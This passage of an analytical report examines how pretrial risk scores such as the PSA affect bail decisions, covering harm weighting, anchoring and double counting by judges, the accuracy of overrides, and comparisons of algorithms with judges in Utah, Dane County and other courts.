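Whether a judge should demand cash also depends on how harmful she thinks the demand itself is. Suppose she thinks ten demands for cash are as bad as one new arrest, so an arrest counts as 1 unit of harm and a demand for cash as 0.1. Releasing the first man has an expected harm of 0.30. Demanding cash has an expected harm of 0.22, which is 0.1 for the demand plus 0.12 for the 12 percent chance of an arrest, so she should demand it. For the second man, the expected harm is 0.30 with release and 0.43 with cash bail, so she should release him.

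A judge who uses only the risk score would demand cash from both defendants, because 0.30 is more than 0.1. She would in effect ignore any crime a defendant commits after paying bail.

Researchers can estimate the last two rows of the table, but not the four above them, by comparing similar people who got different decisions. The last two rows are enough for this judge to make the choice.

### How the Utah results depend on costs

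Imai and colleagues used the Utah trial to test whether judges did better with the PSA or without it, under many different assumptions about costs. They had all the files the judges read, and they used a language model to turn the police statements into data. This makes it more plausible than in Dane County that they accounted for everything behind a judge's decision. They have not built a triage score that a court could use.

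They fixed the cost of a new arrest after release at 1 and varied three other quantities:

- the cost of demanding cash;
- the cost of a new arrest after cash bail;
- regret, an extra penalty for a decision when the defendant would have stayed out of trouble under the other one.

The larger the penalty assigned to cash bail, the more often judges did better with the PSA, because the PSA made them more lenient. Including a little regret also favored the PSA, because it penalized needless demands for cash. Including more regret added less to this advantage, because it also penalized releasing people whom cash bail would have stopped. Penalizing arrests after cash bail more heavily usually favored the PSA too, but it had the opposite effect for violent arrests when regret was left out.

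The published percentages allow a rough version of this calculation. With the PSA, judges detained or demanded cash from 5.3 fewer people per 100, and 0.8 more people per 100 had a new arrest. Ignoring regret, anyone who thinks one additional arrest is less bad than about six demands for cash would prefer the judges' decisions with the PSA. Someone who thinks an arrest is ten times as bad as a demand for cash would prefer their decisions without it.

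These percentages also offer a check on the 5 percent estimate from Dane County. Dividing 0.8 by 5.3 suggests that, among the people whose decisions changed, harsher treatment would have stopped about 16 percent, after subtracting any it made worse. This calculation doesn't require researchers to know everything the judge knew, because the trial randomized who got the PSA. But the result is very uncertain, with a simple 95 percent interval from below zero to about 43 percent. Bail's effect in Utah could be similar to its effect in Dane County or much larger.

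Imai and colleagues also derived a simple decision rule for each set of weights on the possible harms, using at most two questions about the defendant. When they gave more weight to both cash bail and regret, the value of the judges' decisions fell much more steeply than the value of these rules. For missed court dates, the best rule assigned cash bail far less often once they counted a missed date after cash bail as a harm, at least when regret was low. A rule based only on risk would not have reflected this change.

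### Does detention change the answer?

Even if bail deters nobody, jail can still prevent crime while it lasts. In the Utah trial this is true by definition, because a defendant in jail could not miss a court date or be newly arrested. The lower rate of new felony charges just above Virginia's cutoff is also consistent with this effect.

Detention prevents more crime the longer it lasts. Suppose a man, if released, has a 30 percent chance of being arrested during a 180-day case, and the risk is spread evenly over that time. If he needs nine days to raise $500 for bail, he spends a twentieth of the case in jail, which lowers his risk by about 1.5 percentage points. Holding him until the case ends lowers it by all 30 points.

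Full detention prevents every arrest that would have followed release, so the defendants at highest risk are also those for whom it prevents the most arrests. A risk score is therefore better suited to choosing whom to detain for months than to choosing whom to ask for $500 bail.

The Dane County trial provides little evidence about this use of a score. The PSA did not detectably increase time in jail, so there was no measurable additional detention that could have prevented crime.

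Weak prediction does more harm when the decision is more severe. If Pennington County had jailed 100 of its released defendants with the highest score for new arrests until their cases ended, it would have kept about 50 of them from being arrested again, but it would also have jailed about 50 who would not have been arrested anyway. Jail might also have only postponed some of the crime until after the case, a period most pretrial studies don't cover.

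Some legal scholars object to detention on these grounds even if the forecasts are right. Sandra Mayson, a law professor quoted by The Appeal, argues that courts should require the same level of danger to detain a defendant as to detain someone not accused of any crime. In her view, a 3 percent chance of violence doesn't justify locking up a person awaiting trial if it wouldn't justify locking up a member of the public.

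## Do judges anchor on the score?

Weak prediction and ineffective bail would limit a score's value even for a judge who reasoned perfectly. Judges may also reason badly about the score. One suspected mistake is anchoring, in which a first number pulls a later estimate toward it, regardless of how informative the number is. An anchored judge moves toward a misleading score as readily as toward a good one, so her decisions could change without improving.

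Anchoring is easy to confuse with automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice without checking it. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two common forms of automation bias: people may miss a system's mistakes, or follow its advice without considering contradictory information. A judge may also reasonably move toward a score because it is evidence about the defendant. Anchoring, automation bias and reasonable updating all make her more likely to agree with the recommendation, but they predict different behavior in other situations.

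| What the judge sees | Reasonable updating | Anchoring | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number she knows is random | She ignores it | She moves toward it | She ignores it, because it isn't advice |
| A score that conflicts with the file | She moves less than usual | She moves about as far as usual | She accepts it without noticing the conflict |
| A score based only on facts she has already weighed correctly | She doesn't move | She moves toward it | She accepts it |

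To test for anchoring, researchers can alter some scores without telling participants. If people shift their judgments equally far toward accurate and altered scores, they aren't telling them apart. That doesn't prove they are anchoring, because someone who trusts the tool and can't spot its mistakes could reasonably give every score the same weight. A number that people know is meaningless makes a clearer test, because they have no good reason to give it any weight.

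### Dice and prison sentences

*Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three experiments on whether irrelevant numbers influence the sentences that experienced legal professionals choose. Participants considered a demand for a particular sentence before choosing their own. In one experiment, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In another, the researchers told participants that it was random. In the last, participants produced the number themselves by throwing a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded. Those who rolled low gave a shoplifter an average of about five months in prison, and those who rolled high gave about eight.

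Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe a similar result with judges in *Anchoring effect*. A computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months for the same crime. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, which is more than a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

The dice experiments were small, with 42, 39 and 52 participants, but many others found effects in the same direction. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. It measured the effect as the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the typical spread of answers. The effect was 0.58 between people who saw an anchor and people who didn't, and 0.91 between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one. If answers follow a bell curve,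 an effect of 0.91 means that a random person who saw the high anchor would give a higher answer than a random person who saw the low one about 74 percent of the time.

Anchoring affected legal professionals only slightly less than laypeople. The effect was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for laypeople in comparisons of high and low anchors, and the difference could be due to chance. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that journals may have favored studies that found anchoring, which would exaggerate all these figures. But *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from many fields, found that the effect remained large after accounting for this kind of bias. The effect was weaker or absent when people happened to see a number but didn't have to consider it, whereas courts ask judges to consider risk scores.

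Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. Some think that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. A judge who considers a high score might remember the defendant's missed court dates more easily than his steady job. Others think that the anchor changes only the number people write down, not their beliefs. If so, a high score could lead a judge to set higher bail without changing how likely the judge thinks the defendant is to miss court. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't favor either explanation.

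### Experiments with genuine risk scores

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, tested how people respond to genuine predictions about defendants. They recruited 103 Americans online, most of whom had served on a jury. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants then saw an algorithm's prediction, which they knew was right 68 percent of the time, and predicted again.

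The advice changed 390 of the 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 percent. Participants switched to the algorithm's prediction in 340 cases and away from it in the other 50. Agreement with the algorithm rose from 71.7 to 77.3 percent, but accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 percent. Every switch either corrected a mistake or created one, so these figures imply about 230 corrections and 160 new mistakes.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to make the algorithm's advice more influential, using groups of 20 people. Telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended didn't make them more likely to follow the advice, even if the algorithm was mostly right at first. Neither did paying them for correct predictions. They followed the advice more often only when the researchers paid them to. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

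Green and Chen asked 554 people online to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Each participant judged 25 real defendants, in steps of 10 percentage points, and 304 of the participants also saw an algorithm's estimate. The researchers scored each prediction with this formula:

Score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested, and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30 percent earns 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1.

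Participants averaged 0.756 without the algorithm's estimate and 0.786 with it, while the algorithm alone averaged 0.807. Their false positive rate fell from 17.7 to 14.8 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for the algorithm. The estimate helped, but participants would have done better by copying it. The ten people who said they had followed it completely averaged 0.81, and the nine who said they had ignored it averaged 0.77.

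In this experiment, participants relied on the score too little. They read the same five facts that the algorithm used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost no extra information. The algorithm's influence averaged 0.61 on a measure much like the weight of advice, where 1 would mean copying its estimate exactly. Participants also judged their own ability poorly, as those who were more confident in their predictions tended to do worse.

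The influence of 0.61 measures how far people moved their probability estimates, whereas the 7.6 percent counts only yes-or-no predictions that changed. Someone who raises her estimate from 20 to 40 percent has changed her mind considerably but would still predict "no new crime." Grgić-Hlača's participants also gave an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

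### What happens when the score is wrong

Researchers tested altered scores in another online experiment, also published in 2019. Participants read descriptions of 40 real defendants and rated each one's risk on a scale up to 10. Beside each description, one group saw the defendant's COMPAS score lowered by 3 points and the other saw it raised by 3, except where that would have taken it off the scale. The first group's ratings averaged 3.9 and the second group's averaged 6.0. The scores the two groups saw differed by at most 6 points, so at least a third of that difference carried over into their ratings.

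The same researchers also ran a version with unaltered scores and 75 people in each group. Participants predicted correctly 54 percent of the time without COMPAS and 51 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65 percent of the time. A written warning that COMPAS might be biased against minority offenders did not significantly change accuracy.

These experiments suggest that people move a moderate distance toward whatever score they see, which is too little when the score is better than their own judgment and too much when it is wrong. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so could trust in a tool that participants had no reason to doubt. Those who saw altered scores believed the scores were genuine, and the few lines they read about each defendant gave them little chance of noticing the error. Telling another group that the scores were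 random would separate the two explanations.

### When averaging helps

A judge who moves partway toward a score is roughly averaging it with her own view. Averaging two estimates often cancels some of their errors, but only if the errors differ.

Suppose she puts weight w on the score and 1 − w on her own estimate. Let σh be the typical size of her error and σa the typical size of the score's error. Their correlation, ρ, is 1 if they always err together in the same direction and in the same proportion, and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If neither estimate is too high or too low on average, the variance of the final error, which is its average square, is:

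(1 − w)²σh² + w²σa² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa

Suppose a judge gives equal weight to her own estimate and the score, and each has a typical error of 1. The variance of the combined estimate's error is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance falls by half, from 1 to 0.5. If the correlation is 0.9, it falls only to 0.95. If the correlation is 0.9 and the score's typical error is 1.5, the variance is 0.25 + 0.5625 + 0.675, or about 1.49, which is 49 percent higher than if she had ignored the score.

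The weight that minimizes the variance is:

Best w = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

If this comes out below 0, she should ignore the score, and if it comes out above 1, she should copy it.

| Score's typical error, relative to the judge's | Correlation | Change in variance with equal weights | Best weight on the score | Change with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | −50% | 0.5 | −50% |
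| The same | 0.9 | −5% | 0.5 | −5% |
| 1.5 times as large | 0 | −19% | 0.31 | −31% |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.9 | +49% | 0 | None |
| 0.8 times as large | 0.9 | −23% | 1 | −36% |

When two estimates share most of their errors, a compromise between them adds little accuracy. The judge should use the more accurate one unless they are almost equally good. A less accurate score is worth consulting only if ρ, the correlation between its errors and hers, is smaller than σh/σa, the ratio of her typical error to the score's. If the score's typical error is 1.5 times hers, ρ must be below 0.67.

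Even a useful score does harm if the judge gives it more than twice its best weight. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for that same score is about 0.14, which reduces the variance by 4 percent, while weighting the score and her own judgment equally increases it by 19 percent. Anchoring could therefore cancel or reverse a score's benefit.

Judges don't write down numerical risk estimates, so researchers can't calculate ρ from court files. ρ is probably high, because the judge and the tool rely on much of the same criminal record. If that record leaves out something important, such as a new job or a recent threat, both may be wrong about the same defendant. The correlation should be lower where judges have a lot of information that the tool doesn't use, or where their estimates vary with fatigue and other irrelevant influences.

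### Counting the same facts twice

Shared information can cause a different mistake if the judge treats the score as an independent opinion. Suppose 20 percent of defendants miss court, or odds of 1 to 4. The judge reads that this defendant has missed court dates before, and correctly doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a 33 percent chance. Then she sees a high score. It is high only because of those missed dates, but she takes it as new evidence and doubles the odds again to 4 to 4, a 50 percent chance.

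The same mistake makes her too optimistic about a defendant with a clean record. If a clean record halves the odds, his chance of missing court is about 11 percent. If she halves the odds again because of his low score, she gets about 6 percent.

Double counting differs from anchoring because it can push the judge's estimate past the score. In the first example, her initial estimate and the score were both 33 percent, so averaging them could not have produced 50 percent. Her move to 50 percent would be justified only if the score contained new evidence as strong as her own.

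When Dane County's commissioner had the PSA, he became stricter with high scorers and more lenient with low scorers. Both double counting and sensible use of an informative score would produce this pattern. Researchers would need to know whether his risk estimates became too extreme to tell the two explanations apart, but he didn't record any estimates.

Green and Chen found signs of double counting in their experiment. Participants were more likely to predict a higher risk than the algorithm did if the defendant was young, had missed court before, or had more arrests and convictions. The algorithm had already counted all of these facts. It was also well calibrated, so there was no general reason to raise its estimates.

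When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). When it was lower, its influence was about the same for both. Participants responded to race directly and also to prior convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. Judges could therefore raise their estimates more for Black defendants even if the score doesn't use race.

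The best evidence of double counting among professionals comes from medicine. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how radiologists use an algorithm's predictions. The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026). The predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but contextual information that the algorithm didn't have did.

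Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the algorithm's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information. The mistakes don't necessarily cancel out, because a radiologist who makes both could keep her own view when the algorithm disagrees and become too certain when it agrees.

Newer work also treats these as separate problems. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, found that they gave the advice too little weight, as the radiologists had. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's, with separate measures of how much she trusts the AI and how well she understands that their evidence overlaps. If judges resemble this worker,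 training them to trust a score more could make double counting worse. They would also need to know which facts the score already includes.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is best to have people decide some cases alone and the algorithm decide others, with people rarely using its help. The averaging formula gave a similar result, since a compromise is seldom the best use of two similar estimates. Courts have less freedom than hospitals to divide cases this way. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that leaving bail decisions entirely to a machine would be illegal in the United States, because federal law gives defendants a right to have a court review their detention.

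### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi doubt that judges anchor on the score. They point out that judges often override recommendations and that the score's influence in Virginia declined over time. They see no evidence that judges treat algorithms as mental shortcuts, which they think should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. They also describe the effects in laboratory experiments as modest.

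Court data from Utah and Virginia show that judges did not simply defer to the score. Judges who saw it followed fewer than half of its recommendations for leniency.

But frequent overrides don't rule out anchoring. A judge who would set bail at $2,000 without a score might set it at $1,000 after seeing a recommendation for a signature bond. The court would record an override, even though the recommendation had halved the bail. A judge could also override three recommendations in ten after reading those files closely, and approve the other seven without reading anything. Her override rate would suggest that she was reviewing all her cases carefully.

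Whether a judge relies too much on a score also depends on how much it improves on her own judgment. If it adds nothing to what she knows, any change it causes in her decisions is too much, even the few percentage points that researchers found in Dane County. If it predicts clearly better than she does, agreeing with it three times out of four may be too little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's evidence shows that judges' reliance is limited, but not whether it is excessive.

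An altered score would be a better test, but a court can't ethically give judges false information about real defendants. Researchers can sometimes use accidental errors instead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which used calculation errors in sentencing guidelines and found evidence consistent with anchoring. This suggests that anchoring also happens outside the laboratory, but it isn't conclusive, because a judge who believes she should start from the guidelines may follow a miscalculated recommendation out of duty, without being anchored.

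Angelova and colleagues found that release rates changed sharply where the recommendation switched, but this doesn't prove anchoring either. Judges in their study saw only the final scores, so even a reasonable judge would have treated defendants on either side of the boundary differently.

### How well the experiments apply to judges

The use of laypeople is a smaller problem than it seems, because legal professionals were almost as susceptible to anchors as other people, and the radiologists made serious mistakes in using an algorithm despite their training. Nothing in these results suggests that legal training or experience would protect a judge from such errors.

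The type of decision matters more. Most legal experiments on anchoring ask for an amount, such as damages or months in prison, and even a small anchoring effect changes the answer. At a first hearing, the judge mainly chooses between two kinds of bond, so a higher estimate of risk changes that choice only if it crosses her threshold for demanding cash. Anchoring is therefore more likely to affect how much cash she demands than whether she demands it.

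The yes-or-no predictions in Grgić-Hlača's experiment are closer to this choice. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, as it did in the first year of the Dane County trial. The exact match is surely a coincidence, since the people, tools and tasks all differed, but the similarity to the court results suggests that laboratory experiments don't greatly exaggerate how often a score changes a decision.

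Judges also have much more to consider than the online participants did, such as affidavits and lawyers' arguments. In the studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, Bystranowski and colleagues found a somewhat smaller effect with detailed written material (0.43) than with short descriptions (0.55). But the few studies with audio or video had the largest effect, so more realistic material doesn't reliably weaken anchoring.

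Other numbers in the courtroom can also influence judges. A 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konečni, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found that judges setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A prosecutor's high bail request might therefore outweigh a low score. But where prosecutors also see the score, as in Dane County, a low score might lead them to request lower bail.

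Half-hour experiments also can't show how judges use a score after years of practice. Judges might learn when it is useful, stop looking at it, or start accepting it automatically on busy days. In radiology, where experiments have the same limit, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* examines diagnoses of real patients and points to uneven agreement between doctors and AI that experiments may miss.

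Anchoring probably affects judges somewhat, but weak prediction and ineffective bail could be enough to explain why arrests and missed court dates in Dane County didn't change. To measure anchoring's contribution, a court could ask judges to write down their own estimate of risk before they see the score and a second estimate afterwards. Researchers could then check whether judges moved further toward the more accurate scores. They would also need a group of judges who wrote down only a final estimate, because committing to a number first can change how people respond to advice.

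## When judges override a score, are they right?

Judges who see a risk score often override it. They did so in about 18 percent of cases in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 25 percent in Dane County and 52 percent in Utah. An override improves a decision if the judge has important information that the algorithm lacks, but makes it worse if she is reacting to something irrelevant.

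A sample report from the mid-Atlantic city shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. The defendant scored 4 out of 6 for risk of new arrest and 5 out of 6 for risk of missing court, and the algorithm recommended release with in-person check-ins. The algorithm ignored other facts in the report, including that the defendant was homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial officer recommended detention, citing a threat to other people, signs of a potentially harmful mental illness, and the defendant's existing pretrial release for similar charges. The judge had to decide which of these facts changed the risk and by how much.

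### Private information and noise

Suppose a judge has a hunch about how far each defendant's true risk differs from his score. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, the hunch combines private information, U, with noise, ε. Let σU be the typical size of the true difference and σε the typical size of the noise. Her typical error is σU if she uses the score alone and σε if she adjusts it by the full hunch. The full adjustment therefore reduces her error only if her hunches contain more information than noise.

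She can do better by discounting them. If the noise is unrelated to the true difference, the best share of each hunch to count is:

σU² / (σU² + σε²)

Suppose σU is 5 percentage points and σε is 10, so a judge should count 25/125, or 20 percent, of her disagreement with the score. A defendant's score implies a 45 percent chance of missing court, but his employer has come to the hearing, and the judge thinks the chance is only 30 percent. She should count a fifth of that 15-point difference, which lowers the estimate to 42 percent. If she requires cash bail when the risk is above 40 percent, she should still require it here, even though her hunch contains some real information. A judge whose noise is only 2 points should count 86 percent of the same difference, which lowers the estimate to about 32 percent, so she should release him without cash bail.

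Counting overrides doesn't show which kind of judge is making them. In an invented example, two judges each decide 100 cases, and the recommendation is right in 70 of each judge's cases.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that correct a mistake | 12 | 6 |
| Overrides that create a mistake | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 62 |

Judge B does no better than chance. Because 30 percent of the recommendations are wrong, 20 cases picked at random would include six wrong ones on average. To improve on the algorithm, a judge has to be right in more than half of her overrides, although random overrides would be right only 30 percent of the time.

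### How 62 judges compared with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues report in the *Review of Economic Studies* (2025) that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. Their 2023 working paper gives the same figures and describes the setting and calculations in detail.

The working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention only for defendants with the highest score for new arrests, about 16 percent of the total. Judges released 54 percent of those defendants. They also overrode the algorithm in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release.

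These judges usually decided before the hearing, based on the written report. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders added little. Researchers can therefore see most of what the judges knew, which is rarely possible in court.

The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was, on average, 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm decide would prevent about 300 offenses a year without detaining more people. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

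The differences between judges also lasted, so luck alone doesn't explain them. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, the correlation between judges' performance in the two halves was 0.64 after they corrected for statistical noise.

They also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. This estimate is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, with a simple 95 percent interval of about 42 to 97 percent. It also implies, strangely, that the people judges detained were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. Among the 83 percent of defendants who went free, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, and the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if everyone had gone free. Both figures can be right only if about 9 percent of the detained defendants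 would have committed misconduct if released.

That would be surprising, because detained defendants had higher scores on average, and high scorers who were released committed more misconduct than low scorers. But the 14.7 percent figure is an extrapolation with a margin of error of about 2 points. At the top of that range, the rate for detained defendants would be about 20 percent, and the judges would do better than a lottery overall.

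Comparing judges with the algorithm needs less extrapolation, because judges released most of the people the algorithm would release. In the more cautious version, which extends the trend only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

To study what sets good judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups. They put a judge in the weaker group if they were at least 90 percent sure that she did worse than the algorithm, and everyone else in the stronger group. The stronger group therefore probably includes some who did worse than the algorithm, but its average misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's. The weaker group's rate was 3.5 points higher.

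The two groups did not differ in experience, gender, race, political party, or whether the judges had a law degree or had worked as prosecutors. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. That could be chance, since the researchers tested many characteristics and only this one stood out.

The stronger and weaker judges used the facts behind the score in much the same way. For each group, the researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only those facts. The stronger judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come mostly from how they used other information.

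The way the weaker judges used the written reports explains a small part of their poor results. They were more likely than the stronger judges to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors that did predict it, such as a perceived threat to others. But even a model that included the extra facts accounted for only 1 of the 3.5 points. The rest could come from inconsistency, or from reactions to things that weren't in the report.

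Judges had one such reaction after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over their next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Release rates had returned to normal by the fourth shift. If the judges had become better at spotting danger, the extra detentions should have lowered misconduct among the people they still released, but there was no detectable drop.

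The two groups also set different conditions. At the same risk score, the weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail. The stronger judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions. This fits what they said about giving more weight to defendants' health and finances.

The method treats a lower misconduct rate as a sign of better prediction, but supervision or treatment might also prevent misconduct. A judge with an average ability to spot risky defendants could look skilled because she chose useful conditions for them. If so, other judges might reproduce her results by ordering the same conditions, but not by learning to override the score more selectively.

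### How much judges vary

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) for the research organization RAND, found even larger differences in how often judges follow recommendations for release. Fifteen percent of judges followed them less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. A judge's age, previous job and area helped to predict which group she was in, but the characteristics the researchers observed left half of the variation unexplained.

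Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did. Yet defendants in the two groups had the same recidivism rate, and racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without harming public safety.

If that is right, most of the stricter judges' overrides kept people in jail without preventing crime. The main doubt is whether the two groups of judges had similar defendants, because judges in different areas see different cases. If the stricter judges worked in places with more crime, their defendants might have reoffended more often without the extra detention. The detention would then have prevented some crime, even though the two groups' rates were equal.

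The stricter judges may have given too much weight to facts the tool had already counted. Anwar and colleagues found that when judges departed from the recommendation, it was often because they penalized criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) describes a similar pattern in New York City, where judges often overrode recommendations for release if the defendant had unstable housing, past warrants or convictions. The assessment already included all of these factors.

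Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) shows that the gap in New York was large from 2021 to 2023. "Released" here means released without bail or other conditions.

| Charge | Assessment recommended release | Judges released |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |

A judge who gives a fact more weight than the tool does might be correcting the tool, because simple tools round their points and leave things out. Angelova and colleagues checked this in a city where judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone with the same score who wasn't. Release decisions from models that imitated the judges' use of recorded facts led to slightly higher misconduct rates than the algorithm's decisions did, so on balance the judges' weighting of those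 facts made their decisions a little worse.

That test doesn't settle whether judges' overrides are right in New York's violent felony cases. The assessment there estimates the chance that a defendant will come to court, not the chance of violence. A judge who overrides it to detain someone because she fears violence is therefore not necessarily making a forecasting error.

### Would following the algorithm every time do better?

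*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulated having a machine-learning model make New York City's bail decisions. It found that the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) estimated that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

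Rambachan's 20 percent and Angelova's 90 percent are compatible because they measure different things. Rambachan looked for judges whose decisions couldn't be explained by private information or by a stricter view of risk, under certain assumptions about which facts could affect that view. His figure is a minimum. A judge could pass his test and still do worse than an algorithm, for example because her private information is poor.

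The Dane County trial suggests otherwise. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following either the PSA or Llama 3 alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the commissioner's decisions did. Following the PSA alone would also have produced significantly more total errors about missed court dates and violent arrests.

The test of Llama 3, a large language model, took place between April 2024, when Meta released the model, and October 2024, the date of the version of the paper that reports its results. Meta built Llama 3 for general use and did not train it to forecast rearrests in Dane County. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what a newer one would do with the same files.

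*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before a reelection vote, bail judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so following the algorithm more often for a short time brought no clear benefit.

### Why the studies disagree

An algorithm outperformed most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but did worse than the commissioner in Dane County, and the two studies differ in at least five ways that could explain why.

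| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A tool that the city built from local data | The PSA, plus the county's rule |
| Algorithm's threshold | Matches each judge's release rate | Comes from the county's rule |
| Share restricted by judges | 17% | 25% |
| Share restricted by the algorithm | Same as each judge | 36% |
| What counts as a restriction | Staying in jail | Any demand for cash |
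| Who decided | 62 judges, mostly from a written report | Mainly one commissioner, after hearing lawyers |

Local fit may matter more than having a better model. The city built its tool from its own defendants' records and updated it several times, while the PSA did a poor job of separating Dane County's defendants by risk. A better model probably isn't the main explanation, because Angelova and colleagues found that a machine-learning model of the same type as Kleinberg's improved only slightly on the city's simple points system. It lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points and raised the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm from 90 to 95 percent.

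Ben-Michael and colleagues examined 943 first hearings in Dane County held without a PSA printout. The PSA recommendation would have been cash bail for 344 people, while the commissioner required it from 238. The commissioner gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the recommendation would have been cash, and required cash from 89 for whom it would have been a signature bond.

For violent arrests, this difference alone means that following the PSA would produce more errors than the judges' decisions did. Only about 49 of the 943 people had a new violent arrest. In the best case for the PSA, all 49 were among the 195, and none of the 89 would have had one on a signature bond. Following the PSA would then correct 49 false negatives and 89 false positives, but it would also require cash from 146 people who had no violent arrest, so errors would still rise by 8. When an event is this rare,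 a rule that restricts many more people will make more errors even if it identifies every dangerous defendant.

Missed court dates are common enough that the PSA could have outperformed the judges. But if both kinds of error count equally, requiring cash bail is a mistake on average unless the defendant is more than 50 percent likely to miss court. Few defendants in Dane County were that likely to miss court, because the chance rose only modestly with the score. This high threshold and the score's weak ranking of defendants by risk probably both contributed to the PSA's errors.

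The same instrument can look excellent when compared with stricter judges. In Imai and colleagues' Utah trial, out of every 100 defendants, judges without the PSA restricted 52.7 whom it would have released and released only 5 whom it would have restricted. Following the PSA every time would have reduced total errors unless at least 45 percent of the larger group would have been arrested again after release. That is very unlikely, since only about 16 percent of all defendants in that arm had a new arrest. The PSA would probably have done better than Utah's judges because they were strict, and it did worse than Dane County's commissioner partly because he was lenient. Neither result shows much about whether the PSA or the judges were better at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

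Kleinberg and Angelova both avoided this problem by holding the release rate fixed. Researchers could do the same in Dane County by raising the PSA's threshold until it recommended cash bail for 25 percent of defendants, the same share as the commissioner. The PSA might still do worse than the commissioner, but the result would reflect how it ranks defendants and not the county's preference for cash bail. A court considering whether to follow a tool strictly needs both comparisons, because it would be adopting the threshold along with the ranking.

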